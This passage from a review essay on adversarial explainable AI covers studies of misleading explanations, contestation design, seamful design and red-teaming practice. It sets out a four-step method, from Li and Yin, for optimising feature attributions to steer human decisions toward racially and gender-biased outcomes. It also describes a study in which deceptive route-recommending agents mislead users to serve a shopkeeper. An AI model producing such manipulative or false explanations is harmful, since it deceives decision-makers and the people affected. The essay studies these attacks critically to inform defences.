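|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |

People clearly distrusted wrong answers to easy questions. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference in trust also varied by topic. In politics and history, people gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 3.71, compared with 5.00 for correct ones. In biology and medicine, they trusted wrong answers more than correct ones (5.10 versus 4.76), and the same was true in business.

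Fan and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous explanations sound like an expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. This is plausible, but their ranking of particular combinations supports it only weakly. All ten of the least effective combinations and about half of the ten most effective used equations or proofs. The researchers used equations only for maths and logic questions, where just 162 ratings concerned correct answers. That is an average of fewer than four ratings for each of the 42 possible combinations with equations, so a few unusual ratings could push a combination to either end of the list.

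Comparisons between groups also need care. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted correct answers only 0.14 points more than wrong ones, the smallest gap of any age group. The gap was largest, at 1.07 points, for those aged 65 or over, but there were only five of them. Participants with strong initial trust in AI distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than those with any other level of initial trust, with average trust of 5.78 for correct answers and 4.61 for wrong ones, although Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable.

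### How much the matching averages prove

The wrong answers came with misleading explanations and the correct answers with valid ones, so the figures 4.53 and 4.59 do not establish that a good explanation cancels out the effect of a wrong answer. Someone who has no idea how to answer a hard exam question cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and might trust both equally even if the AI gave no reasons. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would also have had to show the same wrong answers without one, as Danry and colleagues did with their verdicts.

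The comparison also leaves out about a third of the ratings, depending on what participants gave as the basis for their trust after seeing the answer and the explanation. Participants who recognised a wrong answer would probably have said that they relied on their own knowledge, which would exclude their ratings and leave those of people who had not noticed the error. The published figures imply averages over all ratings of 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for correct ones, a clear difference. The remaining group is also not limited to people whom the explanation convinced, because the same option covered those who found it unconvincing.

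Participants reported their own trust. They did not have to choose an answer or act on one, and they lost nothing by trusting a wrong one. Fan and colleagues define trust as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but the sample question they publish is about how much people trust the explanation. A person can find an explanation well argued and still choose a different answer. Three-quarters of the AI's answers were wrong, which would be unusual for a product people chose to use.

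A fourth objection is that the non-significant difference of 0.06 does not prove that the two averages are equal, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. To show that they are practically equal, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything larger. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.18. If 0.18 points on a seven-point scale is too little to matter, the averages in this group were close. This objection is therefore less serious than the other three, which concern what the averages mean.

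The experiment shows that people often give fairly high trust ratings to wrong answers with fluent explanations, especially on questions they would struggle to check. It does not establish how much of that trust the explanations caused.

### Changing only the explanation

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) kept the AI's recommendations the same for all participants and recorded their decisions. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. For each case, they saw the recommendation and a feature attribution, then made the final decision.

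The attack works much like the one that makes an image's heatmap show a chosen picture, except that the attacker needs a model of the person who will read the explanation:

1. Collect decisions from people who have seen ordinary explanations. The researchers used 272 people, with 15 cases each.
2. Train a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.
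3. Choose the decision that the person should make.
4. Start with random numbers as the explanation and adjust them in small steps until the network predicts that decision. The numbers must still add up to support the AI's recommendation, so that the two do not visibly conflict.

The attacker needs no access to the AI model, and the explanation is unrelated to how the model works. In the hostile version, Li and Yin steered people towards judging that men had high incomes and women low ones, and that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

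Li and Yin compared people who saw manipulated explanations with people who saw ordinary SHAP or LIME explanations, using between 59 and 92 people for each kind of explanation in each task. They measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups, such as how often participants wrongly judged that men and women on low incomes had high incomes. The manipulated explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and participants generally noticed nothing odd about them. When Li and Yin used the same technique to steer people towards better decisions, accuracy improved in most of the tasks.

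This is stronger evidence than a trust rating, because the recommendations were the same and the study measured decisions. The victims also differ, since the refused applicant receives an explanation after the bank has decided, while Li and Yin's participants used one to make the decision, as a loan officer or judge would. However, the participants were online workers with little at stake, and a judge who knows the case might be harder to steer.

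### Fooling somebody who sees the input, output and explanation

An ordinary adversarial example often fails when a person can see both the input and the output, because someone who sees a picture of a dog labelled "cat" will notice the mistake. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, work out what an attacker can still achieve when a person sees the input, the output and the explanation. Their framework is theoretical, and they did not test it on people.

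One possibility requires no explanation at all. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model classifies correctly, an attacker can alter the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor's mistake. Explanations create further possibilities:

| Output | Explanation | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | A refused applicant corrects the wrong problem, or a bias stays hidden |
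| Wrong | Supports the wrong output | The person has a reason to accept the mistake |
| Wrong | Fits neither the output nor the true answer | Little, because the mismatch is easy to notice |
| Wrong | Fits the true answer, and is vague enough to fit the output too | Even an expert may accept the mistake |

Which of these attacks will work depends on the viewer's expertise and on whether anyone has time to intervene. An attacker can use any of them against a person with no expertise. Somebody with moderate expertise will expect the explanation to match visible features of the input, such as the dark spots on a photograph of skin. Vadillo and colleagues argue that an expert will recognise a plainly wrong output or explanation, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguity. For instance, if a picture contains two objects, the heatmap can highlight the less important one. If nobody has time to intervene,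 as in a self-driving car, the attacker can ignore the explanation and concentrate on the output.

The experiments partly support the idea that knowing a subject protects people from deception. Fan and colleagues' participants were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they relied on their own knowledge, and they spotted errors more easily on easy questions. But the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment knew something about bail, and most of those who saw a misleading explanation still accepted it. Expertise in a subject helps people recognise a wrong answer but not identify which features a model used, so it offers little protection when the output is plausible and only the explanation is false.

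### Deceptive explanations that follow good practice

Researchers in human-centred explainable AI study what kinds of explanation people like and find useful, and have drawn four principles from the social sciences: people prefer a few selected reasons to a complete account, want to know why one thing happened instead of another, care little about probabilities, and expect explanations to resemble conversation. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explainable AI* that anyone who knows what people want from explanations also knows how to deceive them.

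They tested this with 50 people who chose between routes on a map marked with journey times. After each choice, an AI agent recommended a route, typically a longer one, and the participant could change their mind. The imagined motive was a shopkeeper who pays for traffic to pass the shop. Four agents tried different strategies:

| Agent | Strategy | How often people switched |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Buried the participant in true but irrelevant detail | Over 43% |
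| Contrastive | Compared its route only with slower ones | Over 43% |
| Statistical | Discussed general formulas for journey times | 15% |
| Sociable | Flattered the participant's taste | 18% |

All but six participants changed their minds at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their own car, 40% chose the exhaustive one, 38% chose the contrastive one, and 12% wanted none.

The contrastive agent is the best evidence for Masters and colleagues' argument. It gave people the kind of comparison that researchers recommend, but misled them by leaving out the faster routes. The other results fit less well. The exhaustive agent was among the most successful, although it went against the principle of selecting a few reasons. The sociable agent followed the advice to be conversational but persuaded few people. So the experiment shows that an explanation can follow one of the principles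 and still mislead, but not that following them generally makes deception easier. The journey was also imaginary, and people might resist a slightly longer route more if they had to drive it.

Masters and colleagues then designed a plainer agent. It still recommended a route that served its own interests, but it gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed. People switched only 10.7% of the time. The table made the faster routes obvious, so this result does not isolate the effect of removing the explanation, but it does suggest that people are harder to mislead when they can easily compare the options. Masters and colleagues therefore recommend that, where possible, AI systems present the relevant information in a standard format without a recommendation.

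## Design methods that use opposition on purpose

Banks and hospitals usually want their systems to recommend something, so they may not follow Masters and colleagues' advice to leave the recommendation out. Designers can instead keep the recommendation and make it easier for people to disagree with it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this but have tested them mostly in interviews and workshops, and hardly ever on systems in use.

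### Adversarial design and its political origins

The term "adversarial design" comes from DiSalvo (2012), whose book *Adversarial design* examines projects from art, engineering and consumer products. Some present information, such as maps of networks of power and influence. Others use robots or ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday objects and places). In all of them, DiSalvo sees designers challenging people's beliefs, their values and what they take to be fact.

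The idea rests on agonism, a political theory that treats conflict as essential to democracy. DiSalvo draws mainly on Chantal Mouffe's version. DiSalvo's earlier paper, *Design, Democracy and Agonistic Pluralism*, uses it to distinguish politics, meaning the institutions and procedures of government, from the political, meaning the conflict that those procedures never fully settle.

Designers who want to help democracy usually work on its procedures, for instance by redesigning ballots. In the Domus interview *How can design contribute to democracy?* (2018), DiSalvo agreed that simpler and more accessible processes are important, but objected that this approach reduces democracy to a set of mechanisms. A clearer ballot helps people vote but gives them no new way to dispute the choices on it.

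*Agonistic Arrangements* describes a more recent attempt to design for disagreement, based on over three years of fieldwork with environmental justice activists in California's decarbonisation programme. It argues that public consultations often set conflicts aside, and that designers can help activists express those conflicts and make room for them in the process. Evidence of this kind shows how a design can invite argument, but does not measure how often people take part or whether decisions improve when they do.

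### Several people looking at one explanation

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies adversarial design to explanations. It starts from the organisational theorist Karl Weick's work on sensemaking, which is how people figure out what is going on around them. Weick held that people look for an account plausible enough to act on and seldom check whether it is accurate.

Kaur and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a radiologist who uses a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The saliency map highlights part of the lungs and also the markers that identify the left and right sides of the body. These markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. The radiologist might see the highlighted lungs and accept the map, or attribute the odd highlights to the patient coughing and moving. Kaur and colleagues argue that showing the map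 immediately makes these mistakes more likely, because the radiologist has not yet thought about what a good explanation would look like.

Their remedies come from organisations that rarely have disasters despite doing dangerous work, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants. For adversarial design, they suggest that several people with different roles, skills and opinions view the same output in different contexts. In a hospital, each member of the care team would review the diagnosis alone before the team discussed it.

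Variety among the viewers makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault. Suppose each of five viewers has a 20% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five have the same training and overlook the same things, it could stay close to 20%. The person who notices must also be willing to speak up, and Kaur and colleagues accept that the method works only if the group can discuss the problem easily.

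They also suggest ways to make a single viewer more sceptical. The software could list the features that mattered least instead of those that mattered most, or show a case with similar inputs and a different result. A loan officer reviewing a refusal might then see that the bank had lent to someone with almost the same record.

Kaur and colleagues use adversarial design for a narrower purpose than DiSalvo does. Their viewers work for the same organisation and look for errors in a system it has already chosen, whereas DiSalvo's projects let people question such choices. A refused applicant would not be among them. A varied group might also miss a falsified explanation, since the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment could not see what the stand-in model left out. Kaur and colleagues illustrate their theory with invented examples and do not test whether varied groups find more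 faults.

### Looking for a system's seams

A seam is a gap between how designers meant a system to work and how it works in use. The term comes from ubiquitous computing, where engineers usually try to make technology seamless, so that people don't have to think about it. Seamful design reveals some of these gaps on purpose. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) gives the example of a map of a home's Wi-Fi signal, which lets people avoid the places where the connection fails.

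*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI with a story about a bank. A system rejects a loan application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, checks the feature attribution and finds nothing wrong with it. But the bank last updated the system in 2020, when customers could have only three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she could ask for a manual review. Although the feature attribution may describe the model correctly, it cannot show her that the model is out of date.

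Ehsan and colleagues' method for finding such gaps has three steps:

1. **Imagine a breakdown.** The team asks what could go wrong when people use the system, and considers inexperienced users as well as ideal ones. Loan officers might, for example, rely on its recommendations too much.
2. **Find the seam behind it.** Team members pretend that they want the breakdown to happen and ask what they could do to cause it. They look for causes at six stages: data collection, training, testing, data entry in use, use of the output, and updates. They then write down what the designers expected and what could really happen. In Ahmed's case, the designers expected the limit to stay at three loans, and regulators raised it.
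3. **Decide what to reveal.** The team puts a seam on a card for the user if it would help the user act on the recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to another purpose. The team can conceal seams that do none of these.

The pretence in the second step comes from a technique for anticipating failures in high-stakes work such as nuclear engineering. Pretending gives people a definite task, which is easier than thinking of everything that might go wrong. The third step spares the user from reading every possible warning. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining language models to non-experts, similarly argues that designers are always choosing what to conceal, because no system reveals everything.

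### What 43 people did with the method

Ehsan and colleagues developed the story of Nadia and Ahmed with six loan officers, then tried the method in online sessions with 43 people. Each session lasted about 65 minutes. Participants watched an introduction, followed a worked example, and then went through the three steps themselves. Afterwards they applied the idea to a project of their own and discussed what they thought of it.

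Together they wrote 85 seams and chose to reveal 47. One seam was that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict, and another was that updating the model does not guarantee that it follows current policy. The most popular breakdown, chosen by 17 people, was about over-reliance on AI and loss of skills. Of the 47 revealed seams, 35 belonged to the three stages after deployment, where an even spread over all six stages would have put 23 or 24.

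Participants particularly liked being asked to cause a failure. Several said that technologists tend to rush to solutions, and one enjoyed the "super villain thinking". All of them were able to apply the method to other work. One described a system for allocating international aid, whose designers had removed race from the data but then found that the algorithm discriminated by ZIP code instead. Another described airline pricing software that travel agents might have used more carefully had they known it was trained on data from before the pandemic.

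Every participant found at least one seam, but the researchers had supplied sample breakdowns and seams, which weakens this evidence. They had also chosen participants from 258 people who signed up, favouring those who gave detailed examples of their work, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than a typical product team.

A more serious limit is that nobody used the cards to make a real decision. Participants said that seams would improve explanations and help users challenge the AI, but the study did not measure whether a loan officer with a card makes better decisions than one without. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative rather than evaluative" and suggest studying the method over a longer period.

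Only five of the 43 participants were loan officers. The rest were researchers, data scientists, designers, product managers and ethics specialists, so Ehsan and Riedl's later description of all of them as real-world AI users is overstated. No one took part as a loan applicant, and in this study "the user" always means the loan officer. The researchers saw no obvious difference in the number or type of seams that people in different jobs worked on. This does not support Kaur and colleagues' expectation that varied roles uncover more problems, although a short exercise with ready-made examples is a poor test of it.

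The third step gives the company a lot of power. Participants expected conflicts between teams that want to sell a product and teams responsible for ethics. Ehsan and colleagues allow a company with too many seams to rank them by how well they fit its business goals, so a bank could conceal the seam that would be most useful to Ahmed. Participants also wanted to know how many decisions each seam affected, which the method does not calculate. This number would help loan officers decide which warnings to take seriously.

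### Harmful explanations that nobody intended

A company may also mislead people without trying to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) distinguishes such accidents from dark patterns, which are designs that intentionally trick people into doing something. An explainability pitfall is a harmful effect that the designers of an explanation neither intended nor expected. For instance, people may trust a system too much or act against their own interests.

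Their example comes from an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of three robots carrying food to trapped space explorers across a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. Two used ordinary language, one with reasons and one without. The third showed only numbers, its estimates of how useful each possible action would be. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant or which actions they referred to.

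People with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers more than they should have, for different reasons. Those with a background associated mathematics with logical thinking. They rated this robot as the hardest to understand but also as more intelligent, and many believed they could later use the numbers to diagnose its mistakes, although the numbers could show only which action the robot preferred, not why. Those without a background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

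The researchers had not expected this effect and had shown the numbers in good faith. But a company that knew about it could display impressive numbers to win trust, which would turn the pitfall into a dark pattern. An applicant who receives a page of unexplained decimals cannot tell from it whether the bank wants to impress people or gave the page little thought, so an investigator would need evidence of what the designers knew. Ehsan and Riedl do not think that good intentions excuse designers, whom they expect to look for pitfalls.

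Ehsan and Riedl recommend studying more varied groups of users, designing explanations that make people stop and think, and training both designers and users to recognise the problem. For instance, the people who watched the robots might have been less impressed if the software had asked them what would happen with different numbers. Ehsan and Riedl did not test these remedies. The experiment used an imaginary task with no personal stakes, so it shows that such a pitfall can occur but not how common it is in practice.

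### A language model that argues with the explanation

Researchers increasingly give SHAP or LIME results to a large language model, which turns the numbers into readable paragraphs. In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), Suh, Alperin and colleagues worry that this makes explanations more convincing without making them more informative. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues, in which 306 people judged loan applications with AI advice. People who used a conversational assistant based on a language model were more engaged and trusted the system more, but they also trusted it when its predictions were wrong.

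Suh and colleagues propose telling the language model to act as a devil's advocate, arguing against a view to test it. They suggest seven kinds of instruction. The table applies them to the applicant who earns £30,000 and whose refusal SHAP attributed more to income than to debts.

| Strategy | What the language model might say about the refusal |
|---|---|
| Admit uncertainty | The model's score may be unreliable for applicants like this one |
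| Offer other explanations | LIME ranks debts above income, and there are possible reasons for the difference |
| Look for bias | The bank refuses one group more often than another |
| Explore counterfactuals | Clearing the debts and earning £37,000 would also be enough |
| Question the user's assumptions | A loan officer who disagrees may have overlooked something |
| Audit the explanation | Compared with somebody on the same income, debts account for the whole difference |
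| Adjust the depth | A loan officer who has asked technical questions gets more detail |

Auditing the explanation seems especially useful because it reveals a choice of reference data that a fluent summary would hide. But the language model would need more than one set of SHAP values to do this. To make the other objections, it might need a second explanation method, records of other decisions or permission to query the bank's model. Without these, it could easily invent objections that sound as convincing as real ones. Questioning the user's assumptions could even talk a loan officer out of a justified objection.

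Suh and colleagues have not tested the seven strategies and say they need testing. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which groups considered an AI system's recommendations with a devil's advocate based on a language model. Participants saw the devil's advocate as a useful collaborator in deciding how far to trust the system. However, it challenged the system's recommendations without having explanations of them.

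*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance on AI into those that help people understand the system and those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves. A devil's advocate could do both. The second group includes cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI system's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that it helped people make correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A bank's staff might therefore switch off a devil's advocate even if it improved their decisions.

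A proper test would also need to include cases where the AI is right. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are correct, and people would normally accept all 100. If the devil's advocate persuades them to reject half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the correct ones, it prevents five mistakes and causes nine.

### Giving the recipient a way to appeal

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) distinguishes contestability, which lets expert users explore and correct a system, from contestation, which lets the people affected appeal against its decisions. Nadia can question the system because she works with it, but Ahmed sees only the result and would have to appeal. Other researchers use "contestable" for both cases.

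Lyons and colleagues describe a Houston school district that used a secret statistical method to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the decisions, because the company behind the method would not disclose how it worked.

A formal right of appeal may not be enough either. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. The 230 who had appealed against the removal of their content reported missing instructions, unanswered appeals and no access to a human reviewer. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no reply.

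To design something better, Lyons and colleagues turn to Australian administrative law, which lets people challenge government decisions about matters such as welfare and visas. They list features of that system and derive questions for designers from them. Applied to a bank, some of these would be:

| Feature of the law | Question for the bank's designers |
|---|---|
| Good practice is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond | Can applicants respond before the refusal is final? |
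| People can request a statement of the facts, evidence and reasons | What do applicants need to know to challenge the model? |
| The agency usually reviews its own decision first, and an outside body may follow | Will a person carry out the review, or an algorithm that may repeat the same answer? |
| Some reviews cover the facts, others only whether the process was lawful | Can applicants dispute the data and the model's rules, or only the result? |
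| A reviewer may make a new decision or order one | Can the bank decide again without the disputed information? |

The lead author chose the features informally, using her legal training and experience in government, and the team has not tested the list with designers or applicants. Lyons and colleagues warn that individual appeals may not reveal discrimination across many decisions, so they suggest third-party audits, much as an ombudsman investigates problems across a government department.

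*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a contestable AI system must be able to explain its decision, exchange arguments with the person who disputes it, and change its decision-making when the objection succeeds. The person also needs grounds for the objection.

Their example is a system that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. It refuses an applicant who has a job but has taken breaks. The applicant can dispute the result by showing that the employer encouraged the breaks for training. If the breaks were for parental leave, the applicant can instead dispute the reasoning as unfair to parents. A regulator could dispute the model as a whole, arguing that its definition of continuous employment is too strict for everybody. The bank could respond by adding exceptions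 for training and parental leave.

An applicant would learn from a feature attribution only that career breaks counted against them. This gives them something to dispute, but seeing the rule that treats every break alike would give them a stronger case. Leofante and colleagues also stress that the explanation must reflect the model's real reasoning. An applicant given a false reason may spend the whole appeal disputing a rule that the bank never used.

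They propose building such systems with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents claims and the objections to them in a form that a computer can evaluate. They argue for this approach but do not test it on people. They cite user studies in which being able to contest decisions affected how fair people thought an AI system was. That does not establish that the decisions became fairer, since a company could offer an appeals process that satisfies people but seldom changes anything.

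### Red teaming usually comes late

Many companies already pay people to oppose their AI systems. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the problem. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work, or closely related work, on generative AI. Red teaming often began only after developers had built the software (11 interviewees) and occasionally just before its release (four).

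By then, a serious discovery can delay the product and require expensive changes, so managers have a reason not to want one. On the fifth day of testing, one interviewee's boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win. Another red team found a way to pause the sensors behind a weather prediction system, which exposed a weakness in its basic design. The company's leaders eventually ordered the team to stop its attacks.

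Red teams also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers worked opposite 17 senior engineers. Some testers only checked whether a system would produce words from a list of restricted terms, which in one case had four or five thousand entries. Few testers drew on user research, and testers gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom their work was meant to protect.

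The interviewees were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. The figures therefore do not show how common these problems are across the industry. None of the work described was specifically about explanations, but a team designing explanations could face the same pressure if it looked for faults only at the end.

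Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development and research, with both vulnerable and malicious users. For explanations, testers could try to mislead applicants while the bank was still choosing its explanation method and reference data, when changes would be easy. Ehsan and colleagues' participants did something similar on paper when they tried to cause a breakdown, and they enjoyed being free to do so. But their bank was imaginary, so their findings could not delay a real product. Ren and colleagues did not test whether managers would be more willing to hear about faults if red teams found them earlier.

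## How attacking explanations differs from designing with opposition

Attack researchers and designers who use opposition both look for ways an explanation can fail, and both call their work adversarial. Attack researchers want to know whether somebody could falsify the explanation, while designers want to know what its recipients would dispute and whether the system lets them dispute it. The table compares typical projects.

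| | Attacking an explanation | Designing with opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A party with a stated aim and stated access, such as a bank hiding discrimination | People who disagree with the system, or colleagues who pretend to want it to fail |
| What changes | The input, model, data or explanation | The interface, the procedure, or the decision to use the system at all |
| Role of the people affected | Usually none, sometimes targets | Sources of objections, sometimes co-designers |
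| Success | The explanation misleads and the checks miss it | People find problems that matter to them and can act on them |
| Product | An attack, its success rate and perhaps a defence | A list of problems, a prototype or an appeals process |
| What the evidence can show | That a falsification is possible under stated conditions | What particular people noticed, wanted or did |

Attack researchers define the threat model in advance because their results depend on it. For example, Slack and colleagues' system deceives an auditor who relies on LIME, but not one who submits realistic matched pairs. Designers in DiSalvo's tradition do not aim to defeat their opponents, and they would consider a system that nobody can argue with a failure, however secure it was.

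A single working attack shows that people can't rely on an explanation method under the conditions tested, whereas workshops can't show that a method is safe, however many of them turn up no problems. But an attack's success rate doesn't measure how often companies cheat or whether applicants believe the result. Workshop participants can also find problems that no threat model covers. In Ehsan and colleagues' story, for example, Ahmed was denied a loan because of an outdated loan limit, although nobody had falsified anything.

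### One refusal, examined twice

The bank refuses the 22-year-old woman a loan because of her sex, but tells her that her repayments would be too high for her income.

An attack researcher can work without speaking to an applicant. The researcher first specifies that the bank wants to keep refusing women and hide the reason, that it can build any model, and that the auditor can only submit records and run LIME on the outputs. The researcher then builds the deceptive system, checks that real applicants still get the biased decisions, and counts how often LIME ranks the false reason first. In Slack and colleagues' experiment on German Credit, LIME ranked the decoy first in 91% of cases.

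A design team would start by asking people what they would dispute about the refusal. Published examples suggest some of the answers. In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), a bank's system tells a refused applicant that lenders have made too many inquiries about his credit. He still needs to know which inquiries count and how to reduce them. Loan officers have different questions. According to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), an officer checking an approval might want to see similar people whom the bank also approved. An imaginary session about the woman's refusal might produce this list:

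| Person | Possible dispute | What the page would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "My income is wrong" | The figures the bank used, their source and a way to correct them |
| Applicant | "I don't know what to do about the repayments" | A smaller or longer loan that the bank would have approved |
| Loan officer | "We lend to people like her" | Similar applications with their results, and the date of the model's last update |
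| Sceptic, such as a debt adviser | "A man with these figures would have got the loan" | The result of that comparison, who ran it, and how to reach a human reviewer |

The sceptic's dispute is the most relevant to the fraud, but a better page cannot settle it, because a bank that falsifies its reasons can falsify the comparison too. The team would have to change the procedure, such as by letting an outside body test the model that makes the decisions. If the bank objected, the team could recommend against using the system. The loan officer might also discover the discrimination by noticing that all the similar applicants who got loans were men, but only if the bank had not chosen which cases to display.

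Some of these requests conflict with the bank's legitimate interests. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, note that telling applicants they needed an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold. Showing applicants similar past applications could expose other customers' details. The design team would have to negotiate over these conflicts, whereas an attack researcher can leave them out of the threat model.

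The attack researcher and the design team could easily miss each other's findings. The researcher could prove that the stated reason was false without learning that the bank had also recorded the woman's income wrongly. The design team could help her correct the income record and never suspect that the bank had refused her for being a woman.

### Cases on the border

Fan and colleagues showed explanations to more than 200 people, but that did not make their study human-centred design, because they had already decided what the attacker could do. In one scenario, the attacker intercepts a financial assistant's explanation and rewrites it before it reaches the screen, but cannot change the assistant's answer or the user's options. Participants were targets of the attack and rated their trust in the results. As co-designers, they would have had a say in what the assistant should explain and whether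 it should give financial advice at all.

An attack framework can still be useful to designers. Vadillo and colleagues wrote theirs as a guide to fooling a person who sees the input, output and explanation, but they also offer it to developers to help them identify what a reliable system must withstand. A design team could ask loan officers what would make them notice a wrong output when the explanation supports it.

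Human-centred threat modelling comes closer to combining the two approaches. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who do this work. Ordinary threat modelling covers dangers to a technical system, which security engineers often take from standard catalogues, while the human-centred version covers dangers to people and treats them as the experts on their own risks. Researchers ask people about their circumstances, the threats they see and how they protect themselves, then discuss with them what works and what should change. For example, a refused applicant might worry that her partner will open the bank's letter and learn about her debts. Nobody has attacked the explanation in this case, and an accurate one would make matters worse.

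Usman and colleagues' interviewees also said it was hard to turn their findings into product or policy changes. Applicants can therefore help define the threats without gaining any influence over the bank.

Red teaming can serve either purpose. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name to Prussian army war games of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They see red teaming as a collaborative exercise in critical thinking, and complain that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in individual models. They would keep that search but also red team the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement. At the bank, a team testing the model might try to make LIME give a false reason for a decision. A team examining the whole system could ask, before anyone built it, whether the bank needed AI to make these decisions.

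The choice of testers matters too. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers often had no direct connection to users, although one interviewee's team had invited hostile users to help with testing. Hostile users may find attacks that employees miss, but the company still decides what they may attack and what happens to the results. The people affected might choose to test for different risks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that current red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

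Asking people to test a system for bias against their own group can also harm them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examines red teaming by people whom the harmful outputs stereotype. It calls for safeguards during the sessions and long-term support afterwards, because distress can appear late. The study did not compare safeguards, so it does not show which ones work. A bank that asked women to look for sexist refusals would have a similar duty of care.

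In unclear cases, it helps to ask whether participants can change the project's aim. If they can only try to break a system or rate its explanations, the work is closer to attack research, even if they enjoy it and the product improves.

### Judging an explanation by the recipient's purpose

Both kinds of work need some way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argues that designers should decide on an explanation's purpose, audience and context, then study how it affects people. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop this idea.

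In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) divide the audience for explanations into developers, who want to improve a model; operators, such as bankers, who use it to make decisions; validators, such as auditors; and the subjects of its decisions, who may want to understand or contest them. They recommend counterfactual explanations for everyone except developers. However, Slack and colleagues' networks produced counterfactuals that required smaller changes from one group than from another while appearing fair to an auditor, so an explanation can suit its recipient's purpose and still be easy to manipulate.

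The purpose of an explanation also determines how much an attack on it matters. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest prioritising robustness when a regulator audits a model, and speed when a developer is debugging one. They would test whether a property such as stability is useful for a particular task instead of assuming that it is. This seems right for the bank, whose developers have little reason to deceive themselves but may have a strong reason to deceive a regulator.

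*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to measure how useful an explanation is. One of its measures, behavioural value, is the change in how well people decide when they receive the explanation. Calculating it requires a list of possible actions and a payoff for each result.

Suppose a bank has refused 100 women, 20 of them only because of their sex. An appeal costs £100 in time and fees, a successful one is worth £1,000, and only those 20 would succeed. Without an explanation, appealing is worthwhile on average, because 20% of £1,000 is more than £100. If all the women reason this way, the results are:

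| What the bank sends | Who appeals | Average gain per woman | Value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | All 100 | £100 | |
| True reasons | The 20 who would win | £180 | +£80 |
| False financial reasons, which the women believe | Nobody | £0 | −£100 |

The women who believe the false reasons would have been better off with no explanation. Counting how often LIME ranked the wrong feature first would not measure this harm, and would give every substitution the same weight. An explanation that names repayments instead of sex stops a woman from making an appeal she would win, while one that names debts instead of income may only lead her to work on the wrong problem before she reapplies.

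Guo and colleagues also calculate the most that a perfectly rational person could gain from the available information. That figure cannot be negative, because such a person would ignore anything useless. Real people may believe a false explanation, so researchers have to observe their decisions to measure the damage. Even honest explanations may not help much. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

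The calculation depends on the payoffs. It is hard to assign a value to knowing that a bank treated you unfairly, and some people want to know even if they don't intend to appeal. Guo and colleagues allow for uncertainty by comparing explanations across a range of payoffs. A design team could ask applicants what they would gain or lose, which would give the applicants some influence over how researchers measure an attack.

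### Is attack research already human-centred?

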